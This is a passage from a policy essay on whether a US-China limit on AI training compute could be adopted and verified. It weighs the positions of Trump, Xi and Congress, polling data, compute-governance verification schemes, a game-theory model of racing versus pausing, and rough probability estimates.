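An agreement would also need Xi's consent. In Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, and in July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements sound friendlier to a limit than anything Trump has said, but they don't establish that he would accept one, because a government can support standards and human control while training models as fast as it can. Chinese state media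 attacked Amodei's call for slower progress in September.

It is hard to tell what Xi would do if Trump proposed a limit. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it might welcome a limit that stops the leader, or see it as a trap to keep China in second place. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Chips are the obvious thing for a president to offer in exchange for a limit, but China would need those chips to break the limit.

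Congress's power over an agreement depends on its legal form. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are there. An ordinary law needs 60 senators to get past a filibuster. The president can also sign an agreement on his own authority, but then he can restrain American companies only as far as existing law allows. June's export controls on Anthropic's models show that existing law allows some restrictions, but a court might not let him extend it to training inside the United States.

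The Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). If the Democrats have 52 seats in the new Senate, for example, a treaty would need votes from 15 Republicans. New START got 13 Republican votes. Republicans would probably find it easier to support a treaty from Trump than one from a Democrat, so Congress is a smaller obstacle than the other two if Trump proposes one. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. They were refusing to leave AI unregulated, but that doesn't show they would vote to slow it down.

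AI companies can't veto an agreement, though they can lobby those who can. Several of their leaders have endorsed a slower pace, so a president might meet less resistance from the companies than he would have expected a year earlier.

### What the dialogue has produced

The two governments agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, but the White House says "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council says "AI". Both promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

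Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, and he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Reports conflict about what followed in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump and Xi agreed to set minimum guardrails. But EconoTimes points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, so it would be unwise to rely on the claim. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military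 decisions involving AI. President Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement was narrower, saying only that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

This shows that the two governments can agree on AI when neither has to give up a model, a chip or a secret. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* quotes a Taiwanese political scientist, Kuo Yu-jen, who thinks Beijing's aim in the year's three summits was to drag things out and keep talking. Small agreements sometimes come before large ones, however. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had come close to nuclear war the previous October and had been discussing a test ban for five years.

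### What American voters say

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI, though the wording matters:

| Poll | Sample and date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Views on developing superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup | About 3,100 US adults, spring 2025 | Whether to keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |
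| Reuters/Ipsos | About 4,400 US adults, May 2023 | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% said it does |

Gallup's question is the most useful because respondents had to accept a downside. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its question is worded in a way that is easy to agree with, since hardly anyone wants a dangerous technology before it is safe. None of the three questions included a treaty with China, inspectors in American data centres or the risk that China cheats. Support would probably have been lower if they had.

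Voters' answers also don't show how much they care, and strong public support didn't get background checks for gun buyers through the Senate. Elmore's claim that Americans now rank AI above guns and abortion needs better polls to support it. The midterms are weak evidence either way, because there was a war with Iran and voters had many reasons to punish Trump's party. Xi doesn't face voters, so public opinion doesn't put comparable pressure on him.

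### Could each side check the other?

People often confuse the claim that the two governments won't agree to a limit with the claim that nobody could verify one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) deal only with verification and enforcement. They explicitly don't assume that the political will exists, and set out what a pause would require if it did.

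Their "Compute Pause Button" restricts the computing power for training AI, which is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. They describe eleven mechanisms of three kinds. Engineers could build chips that cannot run past a ceiling or that need a renewable licence. Governments could keep a register of chips and check who buys them. They could also limit exports and production. Each mechanism needs people to set the rule, enforce it and check afterwards that it worked, much as a tax system needs a tax code, deductions from wages and audits.

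The level of the ceiling affects who will oppose it. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations, which regulators have proposed as a trigger for closer scrutiny. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A ban at that level would prohibit new models as large as ones that companies were selling three years ago. A ceiling just above today's largest models would have far fewer opponents. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. Such a cluster running at full speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to monitor what it does as well as its size.

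Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly changes to chips, aren't ready. But the two countries wouldn't have to wait for them. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that, as a last resort, they could switch off the largest clusters and let each other's inspectors confirm that the clusters have no power. That would be easy to check but very expensive, because companies couldn't use those chips to run existing models either. Better monitoring would make a limit cheaper, and so easier to agree to.

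Access to secret sites is a political problem as well as a technical one. China might refuse to let Americans into a military data centre, and the Pentagon would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. The test ban talks stalled for years over the number of inspections on Soviet soil. In 1963 the negotiators banned all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. An AI agreement could likewise start with the largest civilian data centres, though it would eventually have to cover secret ones if they had enough chips to train a dangerous model.

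If engineers solved verification tomorrow, Trump would lose part of his argument about falling behind China, but there would still be no agreement unless he asked for one. The lack of a verification method therefore doesn't explain why no attempt has begun, though it is a good reason to doubt that an attempt would succeed by 2028.

### When a limit serves both countries

Critics say a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything) is infeasible because each country gains by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show that this isn't always true.

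In the model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. The value of winning safely is 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A winner who paused always keeps control of the AI, but a winner who raced keeps control only with probability *s*, which they set at 0.85. If control is lost, both countries suffer a cost *C*. When the other country pauses, it pays to pause too if

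$$C \ge \frac{W\,(1-P)\,(1-e^{-B})}{1-s} - 1, \qquad B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma}$$

Here *P* is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, *B* is the head start it gets from racing, and *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is.

Suppose the rivals are evenly matched and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), with *σ* = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races alone, its chance rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in disaster. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. So a country should pause alongside its rival if losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good.

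A different formula applies when the other country races. Together, the two give these results:

| | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race | *C* above 8.9 |
| One country well ahead (88% likely to win if both do the same) | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | *C* above 3.6 |

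Verification matters most in the middle range for level rivals, because there each country would pause if it could see the other pausing. A smaller prize for the winner also helps. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, level rivals can hold a pause together once *C* is above 0.8.

Almost anyone would agree that human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, so the dispute is over the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But a president will decide based on his own estimate. If he thinks racing carries a 1% risk and gives the same head start, *C* has to be above about 38. Trump told a conference by telephone in September that AI would not take over and "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Someone who believes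 that puts the risk at zero, so no value of *C* would be high enough.

In the model, countries also give up little by pausing. When both pause, one still wins the prize, safely and with the same odds as before. This assumption fits a careful slowdown better than a long ban, in which nobody would get the prize for years. If a ban were worth as little to each country as losing, the threshold for level rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7.

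The model's prediction about the leading country doesn't fit the facts very well either. In the model, the country that is ahead is more willing to pause because it will probably win anyway. Trump says the United States is ahead, yet he is the one who refuses to pause. Perhaps he doesn't believe in the danger, or perhaps he is thinking of the next election instead of the national interest. Roussel and colleagues admit their model leaves out domestic politics. They also suspect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

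To show that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, the paper cites events such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and that year's international summit at Bletchley Park, where China was among the countries that signed a declaration. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, and it hasn't been peer reviewed. The paper does refute the claim that a limit must be against each country's interest, an important part of the case for calling a limit infeasible. But it doesn't show that either leader sees a limit as in his interest, or that he could get one adopted if he did.

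### Why waiting could make it harder

A longer deadline usually helps a policy, but Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that a limit on AI may be different because governments could lose the ability to enforce one before they decide they want it. He lists 15 ways this could happen.

The biggest problem is that training keeps getting more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. In two years, it would take about 11,000 at the slow rate, which inspectors could probably still find, but 28 at the fast rate, which would fit in a large cupboard.

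Other changes would be just as hard to undo. A company that has trained a dangerous model can't prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy, and a model that took 100,000 chips to train might run on a handful. If AI systems learn to do AI research, restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less.

Barnett rates how easily each of the 15 could be reversed. He calls five almost impossible to reverse, and all five are technical. He calls four reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, countries' refusal of inspections, and a lack of will to punish cheating. The fourth is cheating on the monitoring of chips. These are one person's judgements, but if they are roughly right, "politically infeasible" describes the part of the problem most likely to improve, and a limit might no longer be enforceable by the time it becomes popular.

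Suppose that each year brings a 20% chance of a shock that makes both governments want a limit, and a 15% chance that they lose the ability to enforce one. The chance that they will want a limit within ten years, while they can still enforce it, is then about 52%. If they could never lose that ability, it would be 89%.

Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China. He doesn't ask them to halt AI now. Some of these measures already have support for other reasons. The American chip rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which should help the government know where chips are. But the rule exempts companies with American headquarters, and it angers one of the two leaders who would have to sign an agreement.

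### Two rough estimates

The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts. They show what somebody would have to believe to reach a low or a high answer, with each step assuming that the previous one went well:

| If the president seriously tries from early 2027 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Xi agrees to a numerical limit | 25% | 60% |
| They settle how to verify it in time | 30% | 60% |
| Congress and the courts allow it | 60% | 80% |
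| It survives for a year | 70% | 85% |
| **All four** | **3%** | **24%** |

The bottom row is the limit's political feasibility. The chance that Trump makes the attempt might be 3% at the low end and 20% at the high end, which makes the chance of adoption

$$0.03 \times 0.03 \approx 0.001 \qquad\qquad 0.20 \times 0.24 \approx 0.05$$

or between about 0.1% and 5%. As with the two health bills that had the same 2% chance, opposite beliefs can give nearly the same answer. If Trump will almost certainly not try but would do well if he did (3% × 24%), the chance is about 0.7%. If he may well try but would almost certainly fail (20% × 3%), it is about 0.6%.

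Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the events that would make Trump try would also make him more likely to succeed. Suppose that there is a 15% chance of a frightening AI accident by the middle of 2027. After one, the chance of an attempt is 40% and its chance of success is 30%. Without one, they are 2% and 5%. Then

$$0.15 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.85 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.019$$

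or 1.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the accident. Somebody who averaged the chances first and then multiplied them would get only 0.7%.

### Who is blocking and who is not

When Trump said that the United States wouldn't allow globalist regulation, he was refusing it, not predicting that it would fail. He has the power to refuse, but an official who repeated his statement as "it can't be done" would be presenting a decision as something nobody could change. The reasons Trump gives are weak. Listeners can't investigate the word "hoax". They can check his claim in the CBS interview that China has no guardrails, and it is wrong, because since 2023 China has required security assessments for many AI services before companies offer them to the public. Those rules are mostly about what chatbots may say, though, so a narrower claim that China has no limit on training would have been fair.

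Some American critics do better, because they name an obstacle and give evidence for it. Roussel and colleagues quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued in October 2025 that a moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is an argument against the United States stopping alone, and anyone who uses it to dismiss a mutual limit addresses a different proposal. One company's plans don't show that the Chinese government would refuse a limit on both countries.

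Xi can also end the discussion. While Trump refuses to cooperate, Xi can call for cooperation without having to give anything up, and "human control" commits him to very little. He should be asked how much computing power Chinese companies would give up and whether he would let anyone check. Until he answers, his supporters shouldn't say that only America is preventing an agreement.

Supporters of a limit sometimes make claims that are hard to test. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than commonly assumed", but they give no date or probability, so no event could prove them wrong. Barnett says there are no clear signs of the point of no return, which may be true but would justify acting now in any year. His details are easier to check, since officials can count untracked chips and measure how fast training gets cheaper. Al Ramiah and colleagues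 do best here, because they separate what they think engineers can build from whether anybody will order it.

### What should change the estimate

Someone who calls this limit politically infeasible might mean that Trump won't seek it, that Xi would refuse it, or that nobody could verify it in time. There is strong evidence that Trump doesn't currently want a limit, but much less evidence about Xi, because no American president has offered him one. Verification is partly an engineering problem that more work would make easier. The label is therefore a reasonable forecast for 2028, but it doesn't make clear which obstacle the speaker means. It is also a bad reason to put off work on verification, which takes years and may be useless if it comes too late.

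Several events should change the figures:

| Event | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Trump tells negotiators to seek a limit on training | The chance of an attempt becomes 100%, so the chance of adoption jumps to between 3% and 24% |
| Trump and Xi issue a statement that mentions a limit on training, at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 or later | Raises the chance of an attempt, and that Xi agrees |
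| They agree only to share safety tests or hold more talks | Raises both slightly |
| The trade truce lapses after 10 January 2027, or China retaliates over chips | Lowers the chance that Xi agrees |
| Chip monitoring withstands a serious attack by government engineers | Raises the chance of settling verification in time |
| Several Republican senators sponsor a bill to limit training | Raises the chance that Congress agrees, and makes an attempt less risky for Trump |
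| An AI system causes a disaster that both governments blame on a loss of control | Raises nearly every figure, unless each government blames the other |
| A company publishes a model that can do AI research without people | Lowers the chance that any limit works, whoever is president |

If none of these has happened by the end of 2027, the estimate for 2028 should fall close to zero, because there would be little time left to negotiate. The estimate for 2030 needn't fall nearly as far, because a new president will take office in January 2029. The 2030 estimate would depend mostly on who the new president is and on how many chips it then takes to train a dangerous model.
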